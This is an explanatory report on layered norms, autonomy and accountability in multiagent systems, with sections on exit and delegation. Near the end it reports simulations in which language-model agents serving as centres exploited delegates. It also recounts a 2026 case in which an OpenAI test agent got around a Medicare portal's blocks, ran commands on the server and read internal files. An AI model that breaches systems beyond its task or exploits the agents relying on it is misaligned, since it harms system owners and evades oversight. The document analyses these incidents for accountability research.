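In the examples, every agent predicts the others correctly. An owner that wrongly believes the community is indifferent punishes entitled users and gets a verdict it didn't expect, while an owner that wrongly fears that the community will sanction it tolerates users it could have excluded. The user's task is harder because it has to be right about both the owner's goals and the owner's beliefs about the community. The model can represent these mistakes, because the goals that one agent attributes to another may differ from that agent's real goals. But it doesn't explain how agents learn from them. Each party moves only once, whereas real owners and communities deal with each other repeatedly and can base their expectations on experience.

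The model also simplifies by assuming that each reaction affects only the party that moved just before. The owner considers what the community will do to it, but the user forecasts only the owner's reaction, so it doesn't consider that it would lose the server too if the community excluded the owner. In practice, an entitled user with a complaint might prefer a small punishment to seeing the whole server disappear from the network. Other members would have the same interest and might press the community to be lenient.

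**Weak sanctions** change the result most directly. In the download example, the owner has the goal of avoiding the community's verdict, and the formulas include no exclusion or fine. In practice, how much an owner cares about a verdict depends on what follows it. An owner that rarely uses other members' machines would lose little by exclusion, so it might rank punishing the user above avoiding the verdict. The table above then gives the opposite answer, and the owner punishes an entitled user who poses no danger. Owners with the largest servers may well be in this position, since they contribute a lot and need little from others. A community could offer them rewards instead, which Boella and van der Torre mention as another way to motivate providers, though their examples use only the threat of a verdict.

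The community must also be willing to impose the sanction. Expelling a large server may hurt the community more than overlooking the offence. If the community ranks peace and quiet above its goal of judging owners, it will do nothing. An owner that foresees this will enforce its own ban, and a timid user that foresees both will stay away. The entitlement then has no effect at any level, although its text hasn't changed. In the model, nobody watches the community, so only its own goals give it a reason to act. A federation above it could give it another reason, but the federation would also have to be willing to impose its own sanctions.

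**Imperfect detection** has a similar effect. In the examples, the community observes everything the owner does. The model lets a designer hide some kinds of decision from the community, and an owner whose punishments are hidden can safely ignore entitlements. But each kind of decision is either visible or not, while most real monitoring catches only some violations. If exclusion would cost an owner 1,000 euros and the community notices one wrongful refusal in ten, each refusal costs the owner 100 euros on average. An owner that expects an unwelcome user to cost it 300 euros will therefore refuse, even though exclusion would cost more than admitting the user. The community could check more often or raise the penalty, but a ranking without numbers can't show how much would be enough.

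*Norm governed multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) adds "defender agents", whose duty is to monitor violations and apply sanctions. The normative system monitors the defenders, and agents subject to norms predict how the defenders will behave. The server community could use defenders to inspect owners' logs. This would give it more monitors, but a lazy defender causes the same problem as a lazy owner, so the community would have to supervise the defenders too.

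In *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, Boella and Van der Torre (2004) sort the reasons for compliance and violation according to an agent's motivations, its abilities, its beliefs and the actions by which it observes its environment. This classification can help a designer choose a remedy. A heavier penalty may work on an owner that doesn't mind exclusion, but it has no effect if the owner's software can't read the community's certificates, and little effect if the owner has never heard of the contract clause. The classification covers only one agent in one normative system, so a designer would have to extend it to a chain in which the owner's reasons depend on its beliefs about the community.

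The model does not cover collusion, because each agent chooses its move separately and there are no joint plans or side payments. For example, if the community obliges owners to punish the sharing of pirated films, a user might offer the owner a copy of each film in return for silence. Both would gain, and neither would have a reason to tell the community. A designer can represent the bribe by giving the owner an extra goal, "get the films", and ranking it above avoiding the verdict, but must first guess that such a deal is possible. Random inspections by a defender might uncover the deal, unless the defender is bribed too.

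An agreement between the owner and the community is worse for the user. The community might promise a valuable owner to overlook the owner's treatment of one unpopular member. The user would still be formally entitled, and it could report every refusal, which would normally help with detection. But its reports would go to the authority that made the promise, and its only other option would be to leave the community.

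Boella and van der Torre support their account of local and global policies with worked examples and report no experiment. The prototype by Pearlman and colleagues shows that programmers can divide authority between communities and providers, but it does not show that owners with a strong reason to refuse someone will give in when threatened with a sanction. Testing this would require varying the size of the penalty and the chance of detection, and observing when owners start to punish entitled users.

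## How much autonomy each level keeps

A server owner that admits an unwelcome user for fear of expulsion has made its own decision, even if it disliked the options. If the community's software had refused to save the owner's ban, the owner would have had nothing to decide. Both owners lose some autonomy, but they lose different abilities. An agent can have any of these three without the others:

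- choosing its own actions, such as which file to download
- choosing whether to accept and obey a norm
- making norms, for itself or for others

Rosaria Conte, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum analysed the second ability in 1998. An agent has to recognise that something is a norm, decide whether to accept it, and decide whether to obey it on a given occasion. A user may think the one-gigabyte limit is unreasonable but keep to it to avoid a suspension, or think it is reasonable but break it once when in a hurry.

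Some artificial agents have only the first ability. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) describes robots that collect nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected zone of nine squares around it. If its zone doesn't touch another robot's, it may take a step that makes the two zones overlap by one square, but not by two or three. It takes the permissible step whose outcome it prefers. It never compares a norm with the waste it could collect by breaking it. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) notes that several frameworks for artificial organisations also make violations impossible.

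Regimentation (making violations impossible) and enforcement (punishing them) affect the user and the owner as follows:

| | Under regimentation | Under enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| User's actions | loses the forbidden acts | keeps them, at a price |
| User's choice about norms | can reject a rule but not break it | can reject it and break it |
| User's own norms | can make rules only for itself | can make rules only for itself |
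| Owner's actions | keeps control of the machine | keeps control of the machine |
| Owner's choice about norms | can reject the limits on its rules but not break them | can reject them and break them |
| Owner's own norms | loses the forbidden rules | keeps them, at a price |

The community keeps all three abilities because nobody regulates it, although owners can leave if they dislike how it uses them.

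An authority can also lose only the third ability. On Saturdays, for example, Rex's Minister can still announce a hunting ban, but it has no effect.

### Private norms, contracts and conventions

*Autonomous agents with norms* (Dignum, 1999) divides an agent's norms into three levels. Private norms are those the agent sets for itself, contract norms bind particular agents to each other, and conventions hold across a society. Agents create some of these norms through speech acts, which are utterances such as promises that change what people owe one another. A server owner might follow a private rule to back up the disk every night, a promise to reserve space for a colleague, and a convention to announce maintenance in advance.

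According to Tomic and colleagues, Dignum proposed that how much autonomy an agent has depends on the type of norm. The owner can drop its backup rule whenever it likes. It needs the colleague's consent to get out of the promise, and it can't change the convention alone.

These levels differ from those of a layered system, where a higher authority governs the rules of a lower one. A convention about announcing maintenance applies directly to the owner and doesn't limit what the owner may promise its colleague. A society could also have conventions about which contracts are acceptable, and only those would add a layer of rules that govern other rules.

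*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, a follow-up by Dignum, Morley and colleagues, describes how an agent weighs such demands. BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) is a common design in which an agent responds to events by choosing among plans. The researchers distinguish obligations, which carry a specified punishment, from standards of behaviour, which benefit the group and carry no direct punishment. Starting work at nine is a standard if everyone in an office does it to make meetings easier to plan, but it becomes an obligation once the employer cuts the pay of people who are repeatedly late.

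The agent ranks standards by their benefit to the group and obligations by the punishment for breaking them. When the condition of a standard or obligation becomes true, this produces an event inside the agent, and the agent looks for a plan to deal with it. The plan may or may not be to comply. An unscrupulous agent with a burdensome obligation might plan to leave the country. An academic who ought to attend the weekly seminar may skip it because of an obligation to make a phone call at the same time.

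Some norms concern the agent's own intentions. In one example, Al has agreed to do a small task for Bob, and by convention he should tell Bob if he decides not to do it. The task hardly matters, but Al will seem unreliable if he drops it without telling Bob. So while Al is still deciding, he has to consider a duty that would arise only if he decided against the task.

Agents in this model can have reasons to meet an obligation other than fear of punishment. Many societies have a standard that people should honour their obligations where they reasonably can. An owner that accepts this standard might admit an unwelcome user even when the community rarely detects refusals and the expected penalty is small.

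The model has large gaps, which Dignum and colleagues acknowledge. They offer no complete method for resolving conflicts, they assume that norms are fixed in advance, and they set aside the case of an agent that hasn't adopted a norm. So they model the decision to obey a norm in more detail than the decision to accept it. Their reasons for letting agents reason about norms are practical. Norms become obsolete, and an agent may have to deal with others that follow different ones.

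### Useful social laws

A global authority could prevent every collision between robots by forbidding them to move. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted laws that prevent conflict but still let every agent reach its goals, and they called these useful social laws.

In their definition, each agent has a set of focal states, which are the situations it might want to be in. A social law forbids certain actions in certain states. The law is useful if every agent can get from any of its focal states to any other by a plan of legal actions that works whatever the other agents do within the law.

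As a small example, let two delivery robots share a loop of six squares, starting on different squares. At each turn, both move at once, and each can go one square in either direction or wait. Each robot may need to reach any square, where it can collect or drop a parcel in passing. Four possible laws give these results:

| Law | Result | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | the robots can collide head-on | no |
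| Never move | no collisions, but no deliveries either | no |
| Move only clockwise, or wait | a waiting robot can block the other forever | no |
| Move one square clockwise every turn | the robots stay the same distance apart, and each reaches any other square within five turns | yes |

The useful law leaves each robot only one legal move per turn. A useful law therefore protects an agent's ability to reach its goals but may leave it no choice about how. A designer who values that choice has to look for the least restrictive useful law.

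Shoham and Tennenholtz applied the idea to traffic rules for mobile robots. Tomic and colleagues explain that, with suitable rules, the robots needed neither constant negotiation nor a central controller.

Finding a useful law can be very hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, and Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, cite the same complexity for fixed systems of norms in general. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. The problem also grows with the number of states the whole system can be in. Ten robots on 100 squares already have more than 60 billion billion possible arrangements.

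Sometimes no fixed law is enough. Huang and colleagues give the example of a producer that makes one item per round and two consumers that both keep asking for it. If the law forbids serving one of them in this situation, that consumer never gets anything. If the law allows serving either, the producer may serve the same one every time. A law that changes from round to round solves the problem by making the producer alternate between the consumers.

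Such changing laws are harder to find. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any method needs exponential time in the worst case, and the law itself may need exponentially many settings. Newcomers also have to work out which setting currently applies. A designer can quickly check whether a newcomer will eventually recognise the norms however it behaves, but checking whether the newcomer could recognise them by choosing its actions cleverly is harder. Recognition matters for the second kind of autonomy because an agent can't decide whether to accept a norm it doesn't recognise.

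In these models, agents can't break the norms. Huang and colleagues suggest penalizing forbidden actions instead, so that agents could choose to break a norm and accept the penalty, but leave this for future work.

### Does layering protect autonomy or erode it?

Layering can protect agents at the bottom from the authority closest to them, which is often the one that affects them most. Rex's permission protects hunters in this way, and entitlement protects users of a server to some extent.

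Subsidiarity, the principle of leaving to lower levels what they can decide, protects the local authority as well. One argument for it is that no level of a large hierarchy knows everything, as Diaconescu, Porter and colleagues point out in *Hierarchical Self-awareness and Authority for Scalable Self-integrating Systems*. Lower levels know their own part in detail, while higher levels see more of the system in less detail. A central decision can therefore impose conditions that some part can't sustain, and if this happens in several places, the whole system may become unstable. In their example of electricity supply, a government sets technical standards such as voltage and frequency, and local communities set prices within their own grids.

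A critic can reply that this only redistributes autonomy, since entitling a user to enter a server means its owner can no longer effectively ban that user. The exchange probably benefits owners in a community of similar owners, because each gives up some control over one server and gains access to all the others, but it harms an owner that rarely needs other servers and has good reason to fear a particular user. Whether layering increases autonomy overall depends on how one weighs a user's access against an owner's control, and none of the formal models provides a common measure for the two.

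The argument that layering erodes autonomy starts from how restrictions combine. If a local owner closes square 3 of the six-square loop, a lone robot can still travel between any of the other five squares by going the long way round. If the global authority instead makes the loop one-way clockwise and leaves every square open, the robot can still reach every square. But if both rules apply, a robot that starts on square 4 can go only as far as square 2, where it gets stuck.

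The remedy is to test all the rules together, which is much easier than finding a good set from scratch. But somebody needs to know every local rule and have the power to object to a combination. If the global authority does this, it has to collect the local detail that subsidiarity was meant to spare it. If the owners do it, they need a way to learn about one another's changes. The test could also cover only the rules that affect travel between servers, so each owner's other rules stay private.

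More seriously, the highest authority may extend its own competence. In the electricity example, communities lose control over prices when they exchange power with the national grid. A government that wanted more control could argue that nearly every local price affects this exchange. Boella and van der Torre's definitions can't represent such a dispute, because they take each authority's competence as given.

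Dividing power among several centres still leaves open how much autonomy each one keeps. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea of polycentric governance in 1961 to describe areas with many formally independent centres of decision-making, which may compete, make contracts or use central mechanisms to resolve conflicts. Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, argues that the three overlooked how much this arrangement depends on constitutional rules, which determine who may decide who makes the other rules. After reviewing 36 papers on environmental governance, he lists the boundary between overarching rules and polycentric governance among the open research problems.

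Defenders of layering can argue that the option to leave limits a community's power. In the theory Thiel describes, people dissatisfied with a provider can leave or set up an alternative, and the provider loses members and contributions. A server community that keeps expanding its powers would lose servers in the same way. This works only if there is somewhere else to go. An owner whose collaborators all use one network may tolerate a lot before leaving, and a user without a server has even less influence. Requiring the owners' consent to any change in the community's powers would protect them better, but it would slow necessary changes.

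### Self-governing groups

Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight principles behind the institutions that lasted. The first six concern a single institution. Under one of them, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, which gives ordinary users the third kind of autonomy. The seventh principle is that outside authorities respect a community's right to organise itself. The eighth, nested enterprises, applies to larger systems and arranges institutions in several nested layers.

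Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis adapted the principles for artificial agents. They wrote the first six in the event calculus, a logical language for stating how events start and end facts, powers and obligations, so that a computer could run the rules directly. They then simulated agents that contributed to and drew on a shared resource, under institutions that followed different numbers of the principles. Institutions that followed more of them tended to last longer and keep more members. Monitoring used up resources, so how much was worthwhile depended on how the agents behaved.

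These experiments didn't test nesting, since the six principles all concern a single institution. Endurance doesn't measure autonomy either, because an institution can last a long time while giving its members little choice. A direct test would put the same agents and resource under one institution in some runs and under nested institutions in others. It would record how many local rules the upper level overrode as well as how long the resource lasted.

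Such a test would first need a definition of the right to self-organise. Diaconescu and colleagues point out that a designer could let higher authorities limit what communities may decide, but strict enough limits would make the right worthless. If higher authorities could only give advice, communities would keep full control but might fail to coordinate, as countries do over pollution. A compromise is to pass decisions up and down several times, so that each level can respond to the others. Their position paper reports no experiments, but it describes existing systems that show what the choice involves.

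EPOS coordinates household electricity use through software agents arranged in a tree, one for each household. Each agent proposes several plans and selects one, taking into account the combined plans of the agents below it. The total reaches the top and comes back down, and the agents then choose again. Residents set how much their own comfort counts against the needs of the grid, and the electricity company can pay them to give up some comfort. No agent has authority over the others, but the order in which they choose affects the result. A large factory at the top of the tree chooses last in each round, so its consumption can upset the balance the households have just reached.

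Diaconescu and colleagues also consider shared computers that receive work from several independent systems. If each system moves its work whenever a computer slows down, the work may shift back and forth endlessly. They propose letting a computer refuse work. A "soft no" gives reasons, which the higher level can ignore, while nobody can override a "hard no". A hard no would let the server owner turn away a suspected hacker without penalty. But a computer could also falsely report that it is full, leaving the other machines to do its share of the work.

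## Tracing accountability through the levels

When a server falsely reports that it is full, other owners' machines have to do its share of the work. Those owners will probably want an explanation, but they can demand one only if the server's owner is accountable to them.

### What accountability means

In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh define accountability as the standing of one party, the account-taker, to call on another, the account-giver, to explain its actions. This standing comes from a legitimate expectation. For example, patients expect a hospital to keep their records private, so after a leak they can demand an explanation and perhaps a remedy. An organisation makes an expectation legitimate by recognising it. If the last person out of a room usually switches off the lights, nobody has to answer for leaving them on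 until the group adopts the habit as a rule.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) sets out the public administration scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum can be a person, an organisation or the general public. It can then ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

People often confuse accountability with causal responsibility, blame and legal liability. Suppose a user's agent deletes a colleague's files from a shared server. The agent is *causally responsible* because its action led to the loss. Whether anyone deserves *blame* depends on what they knew and what they could have done. *Legal liability* depends on whether the law requires someone to pay compensation or be punished. Accountability concerns only who must explain the loss to whom. The server's owner may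 have to explain an outage to its users even if lightning caused it and nobody is to blame. In *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues likewise want separate tools for identifying agents that are responsible, blameworthy, accountable or sanctionable.

Chopra and Singh object to definitions that equate accountability with punishment. A nurse who gives a drug without authorisation to save a patient's life has broken a norm and should explain why, but may deserve a reward. They also separate accountability from traceability, the ability to tell who did what. A hospital can be accountable for a leak even if nobody ever finds out which employee caused it. In *The Thing Itself Speaks*, Chopra and Singh (2014) had already noted that established software design methods support traceability but don't help one party call another to account.

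In their view, only people and organisations can be account-givers. When the hospital's records software fails to tell nurses about a patient transfer, the operator that configured it has to answer for the failure. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos list four abilities an artificial agent would need to answer for itself: dealing with expectations, explaining its reasoning in a dialogue, adapting that reasoning and accommodating human values. An agent with these abilities could help its operator give an account, but it has no money to pay compensation, and suspension may not be a penalty for it.

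Who must answer also depends on the kind of norm. Someone who breaks a prohibition answers to whoever imposed it, and someone who makes a commitment answers for keeping it. With an authorisation, the party that grants it answers to the recipient for making sure that the recipient can use it. So if the server community authorises a user and an owner turns the user away, the user can complain to the community, which can then demand an explanation from the owner.

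Baldoni and colleagues have developed a way for programmers to build accountability into an organisation of agents. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) explains that their accountability agreement records who gives the account, who receives it, when the receiver may ask for it, which task it concerns and what form it should take. The account is a sequence of events. An agreement could let the server community request an account from the owner whenever a member reports a refusal. The owner would then have to list the member's request, the certificate presented, the rule applied and the time of each step.

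This works best when the agents are fairly similar, understand the task the same way and need only a single report. If server owners disagree about whether something was a refusal or a technical fault, the community would need to ask follow-up questions, as Bovens's forum can.

### Following one harmful act upwards

Suppose one member's agent copies another member's unpublished research data from a server and posts it online. The second member wants to know what went wrong, and there are three places to look.

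To establish whether the agent broke a valid rule, an investigator needs the owner's rules at the time, an access log that shows the copying, and a record of who operates the account. It also helps to know whether the agent ever received the rule. If the rule was void or clashed with another, the operator has a defence.

The owner may also be at fault, either for issuing a bad rule or for failing to enforce a good one. The investigator can find a bad rule, such as one that opened every folder to every member, in the dated versions of the owner's rulebook. To show a failure to enforce, the investigator needs other evidence, such as earlier alerts and complaints, the owner's responses to them, and the penalties it imposed in similar cases. The investigator also needs to know whether and when the owner found out about the copying, because an owner that never learned of it needs better monitoring,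 while one that ignored ten complaints needs an incentive to act.

Finally, the community may have left a gap by not requiring owners to protect members' private data. The investigator would check the community's rules at the time, any tests of the owner's rules against them, and any warnings the community had received. If the community had such a rule, the investigator would check whether it noticed the owner's breach and responded.

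| Finding | Who must answer | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a valid rule | the agent's operator | the rule in force, the access log, the operator's identity, delivery of the rule to the agent |
| The owner issued a bad rule | the owner | dated versions of the owner's rules, results of compliance checks |
| The owner failed to enforce a good rule | the owner | alerts, complaints, verdicts, penalties, the date the owner found out |
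| The community left a gap or ignored a breach | the community | dated global rules, its competence, earlier warnings, its responses |

All of these findings can be true at once, so an investigator shouldn't stop at the first one. Otherwise, an owner could blame every incident on a badly behaved agent. A gap is easy to find in hindsight, since someone can think of a rule that would have prevented almost any harm. It is fairer to hold the community accountable for a gap only if it had the power to make the missing rule and some reason to foresee the harm.

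Chopra and Singh apply their method to a hospital that hadn't settled who was responsible for completing patients' lab work. The inpatient departments complained that patients arrived from Emergency with incomplete lab work, but Emergency's charge nurse didn't think this was Emergency's responsibility. Chopra and Singh propose that Emergency commit itself to completing the lab work. Since staff may be overloaded, they also want the hospital to give employees the power to decline work beyond their capacity. If a patient then arrives without test results, the hospital can ask Emergency for an explanation. If the reason is that staff were not allowed to decline work, the hospital has to explain why they weren't.

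The owner keeps most of the records that could count against it, so it could edit the access log or backdate a rule. To detect this, the community could require owners to submit a copy of each new rule and a daily fingerprint of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Chopra and Singh add that both parties should be able to observe whatever a requirement refers to. For example, a ban on copying "private data" is hard to apply if only the owner can see which files are private.

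### The unwatched top

Once the trace reaches the community, nobody is left to demand an explanation. The sanctions that make owners comply have the same limit. In Chopra and Singh's scheme, an organisation can escalate a complaint to another with a wider scope, but a complaint about the organisation with the widest scope cannot be escalated.

Courts are one remedy. Unlike another layer of rule-makers, a court usually decides only the cases that people bring to it and can't write whatever rules it likes. This makes it less dangerous than a more powerful legislature, but also slower. For example, the European Court of Justice annulled the Data Retention Directive eight years after it was adopted. A court also needs a legal rule to apply, so it may be unable to help when the complaint is that no such rule exists.

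Under mutual oversight, the levels answer to each other, instead of each answering only to the one above. In the hospital example, departments answer to one another and to patients, and the hospital answers to its own employees. The server owners could elect a panel with the right to question the community's managers, while the managers continue to supervise the owners. Everyone would then have an overseer, but the owners and managers may collude at a user's expense.

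An independent auditor has less reason to collude, unless it depends on the community for its fees. It can compare the community's conduct with its rules and point out gaps, but it usually can't punish anyone, so its report is useful only if somebody with more power reads it.

Members can also leave, and those who were treated badly can do so without a judge or an investigation. But leaving puts pressure on the community only if the community is worse off without them.

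### When exit stops working

Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026), in *The Delegation Dilemma*, calculate how large a group can get before the threat of exit becomes too weak to deter exploitation. In their model, the delegates in each group hand control to a centre, which makes the decisions. Members of a larger group each bear a smaller share of the costs. Because the costs are spread this way, the centre also loses little when one delegate leaves, so it risks less by exploiting somebody.

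The model uses these quantities:

- *m* is the number of agents in a group, including the centre.
- *κ* is the group's fixed cost per round, which the members share equally.
- *ℓ* is the private loss per round that a delegate suffers by giving up control.
- *d* is what the centre gains, and the delegate loses, in each round of exploitation.
- *L* is the number of rounds in a term, during which delegates can't leave.
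- *δ* is the probability that the interaction continues after any given round, so δ^L is the probability that it continues after a whole term.
- *α* is the probability that a delegate detects the exploitation and leaves when the term ends.

An agent on its own pays κ per round. A delegate that the centre treats honestly pays κ/m + ℓ. Joining is therefore worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, which gives the **minimum viable size**:

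m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

A group also needs at least two members. If ℓ is as large as κ, no group is worth joining for the savings alone.

To find the **largest accountable size**, compare what the centre gains and loses by exploiting one delegate from the start of a term. The centre gains d in every round of the term, for an expected total of d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). If the delegate then leaves, the centre's share of the costs rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1), an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)) in every later round. Allowing for the chance that the delegate stays or the interaction ends, the expected loss is ακδ^L/(m(m − 1)(1 − δ)). Exploitation doesn't pay as long as the loss is at least as large as the gain:

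m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

With α = 0.5, κ = 24, d = 1, δ^L = 0.5 and ℓ = 12, the minimum group size is 24/(24 − 12) = 2. For the maximum, the right-hand side is (0.5 × 24 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5) = 12, so a group can have at most four agents, since 4 × 3 = 12 but 5 × 4 = 20. Thirty agents therefore need at least eight centres, for example six groups of four and two groups of three, and can have at most 15.

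Five is too many, which is easiest to see when each term lasts one round. In a group of four, a departure raises the centre's share from 6 to 8. The delegate leaves half the time, so the centre expects to lose 1 per later round. The chances of reaching those rounds are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, so the expected loss equals the gain of 1. In a group of five, a departure raises the share only from 4.8 to 6, so the expected loss is 0.6.

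Accountable groups aren't necessarily better for their members, though. With these numbers, an honestly treated delegate in a group of four has a cost of 6 + 12 = 18 per round, while an exploited delegate in a single group of 30 has a cost of 0.8 + 12 + 1 = 13.8. A delegate who cared only about cost would choose the large group despite the exploitation. The formula shows when exit can deter a centre, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that larger groups can exist and keep their members.

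Shorter terms can make larger groups accountable. With the settings in the researchers' simulations, the maximum group size is 3 agents if delegates commit for 20 rounds, 7 if they commit for 5, and 16 if they can leave after every round. Better detection also raises the maximum, from 4 to 7 when α increases from 0.25 to 1 in the same setting.

The limit assumes that lost delegates are not replaced and that exploited delegates leave independently. If delegates left together in protest, or if an auditor or court could punish the centre, larger groups could be accountable. If the centre could easily recruit new members, the limit would be lower than the formula gives.

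### Thirty agents choosing their centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, in five matched pairs, to see whether language-model agents would form accountable groups. Each simulation had 30 agents and lasted 20 terms of five rounds. GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of the two models in the study, controlled all the agents. Both simulations in a pair used the same random draws, but one started with a randomly chosen agent at the centre of a group of 30, while the other started with every agent alone.

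With κ = 1, ℓ = 0.6, d = 0.4, δ = 0.99 and α = 1, the formulas allowed groups of three to seven. Each agent was instructed to maximize its own total payoff, and the prompt used the neutral term "alternative treatment" for exploitation. Exploited delegates had to leave their group when the term ended. Before each later choice of group, they had a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin.

| Result | One group at the start | All alone at the start |
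|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Share of delegates' time under exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Every simulation had several centres at some point, but the groups didn't last. They grew to as many as 14 members, lost exploited delegates and formed again. Centres took almost all the gains from sharing costs. When everyone started in one group, centres took more than the total gains, so the delegates as a whole would have been better off alone.

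Every exploited delegate left, but exploitation was still common, probably because departures were often temporary. Former members could return or be replaced, so a centre lost less than the formula assumes. The limit of seven was therefore too generous for these simulations. They show how exit works when members are replaceable, but they don't test the formula under its own assumptions.

The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the situations that the Luna agents had faced and asked it to decide. Both models almost always volunteered to lead, Luna in 96.5% of 4,551 situations and Sol in 99.2%. They differed more in how they used the position. Of the 1,988 situations where a centre could exploit delegates, Luna started new exploitation in 31.8% and Sol in 41.8%.

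Luna and Sol both exploited more often in larger groups. Luna's rate rose from 20.8% in groups of three to seven to 28.0% in groups above seven, and Sol's rose from 31.5% to 44.0%. This fits the theory, but a centre with 12 delegates also has more potential victims than a centre with two, which could raise the rate by itself.

The models' written explanations differed too. In the 440 situations where Sol chose exploitation and Luna didn't, Luna mostly cited the higher costs after delegates left, while Sol mostly cited the prospect of others replacing them, which was reasonable under the simulation's rules. The researchers caution that these explanations don't establish what caused the decisions.

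Five pairs are enough to show that such agents can form several centres, and that exploitation can still happen when detection is certain and agents can leave. They give little indication of how often this would happen elsewhere. Decisions in one simulation share a history, so thousands of decisions aren't thousands of independent tests, and the percentages are less precise than they look. Even if every pair had favoured the agents that started alone, that would happen by chance once in 32 times if each pair were equally likely to go either way. The researchers therefore report the differences descriptively.

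The comparison between the models is also limited because Sol judged situations that Luna had created and never faced the consequences of its own choices. A society of Sol agents might have exploited even more, or its centres might have become cautious after losing too many members.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The case is a useful test of the tracing procedure because several authorities were involved.

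The agent was running in an internal test without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by the government agency Services Australia. It found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Australian documents date the breach to the early morning of 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States, which probably explains why some reports give the earlier date.

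**The agent** crossed the limits Services Australia had set for its portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way around them. OpenAI said it had not intended this.

It is less clear whether anyone also broke the criminal law. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quoted Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that the incident raised questions about whether the law had been broken. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* later said that the agent had broken no current law. But it also said that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation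 doesn't show that the conduct was legal.

The two local authorities were OpenAI, which controlled the agent, and Services Australia, which controlled the portal. Neither stopped the agent or noticed what it had done at the time. OpenAI discovered the breach in a later review of billions of test and training runs, begun after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

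The news then took a long time to reach the government's leaders:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. |
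| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office is told. |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach and about four weeks after recording it. The government was partly responsible for the nine days between the email and the call to the prime minister's office. Services Australia had classed the incident as low impact, and its staff spent the first days confirming the weakness.

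Kwon answered to Parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but that in future it would notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that OpenAI had begun monitoring models in real time during training and had reported another hack to New South Wales within 48 hours.

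The hearing had most of the elements in Bovens's definition. OpenAI explained its conduct, committee members asked questions, and the chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI faced no formal consequences, and HeadTopics reported that nobody expected any, but a company can be held to account under Bovens's definition without being punished.

**The global authority** here is the Australian state, which had no mandatory reporting system for AI incidents of this kind. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review, issued on 24 September, covered reporting duties and whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient. A reporting duty would not have prevented the breach. At most, it could have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Finding the breach sooner would have required better monitoring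 by OpenAI or Services Australia.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported the government's plan to require companies to report rogue models immediately. The recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), was to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty yet. The government also plans a new regulator and is considering an offence of failing to prevent such incidents.

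The review shows how hard it is to monitor the highest level of authority. The prime minister's own department led an inquiry into how the government had prepared and responded, and the government published the recommendations but not the findings. Parliament obtained part of the missing record on 23 November, when the responsible minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. These revealed the nine-day delay inside the government.

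## Layered rules for language-model agents

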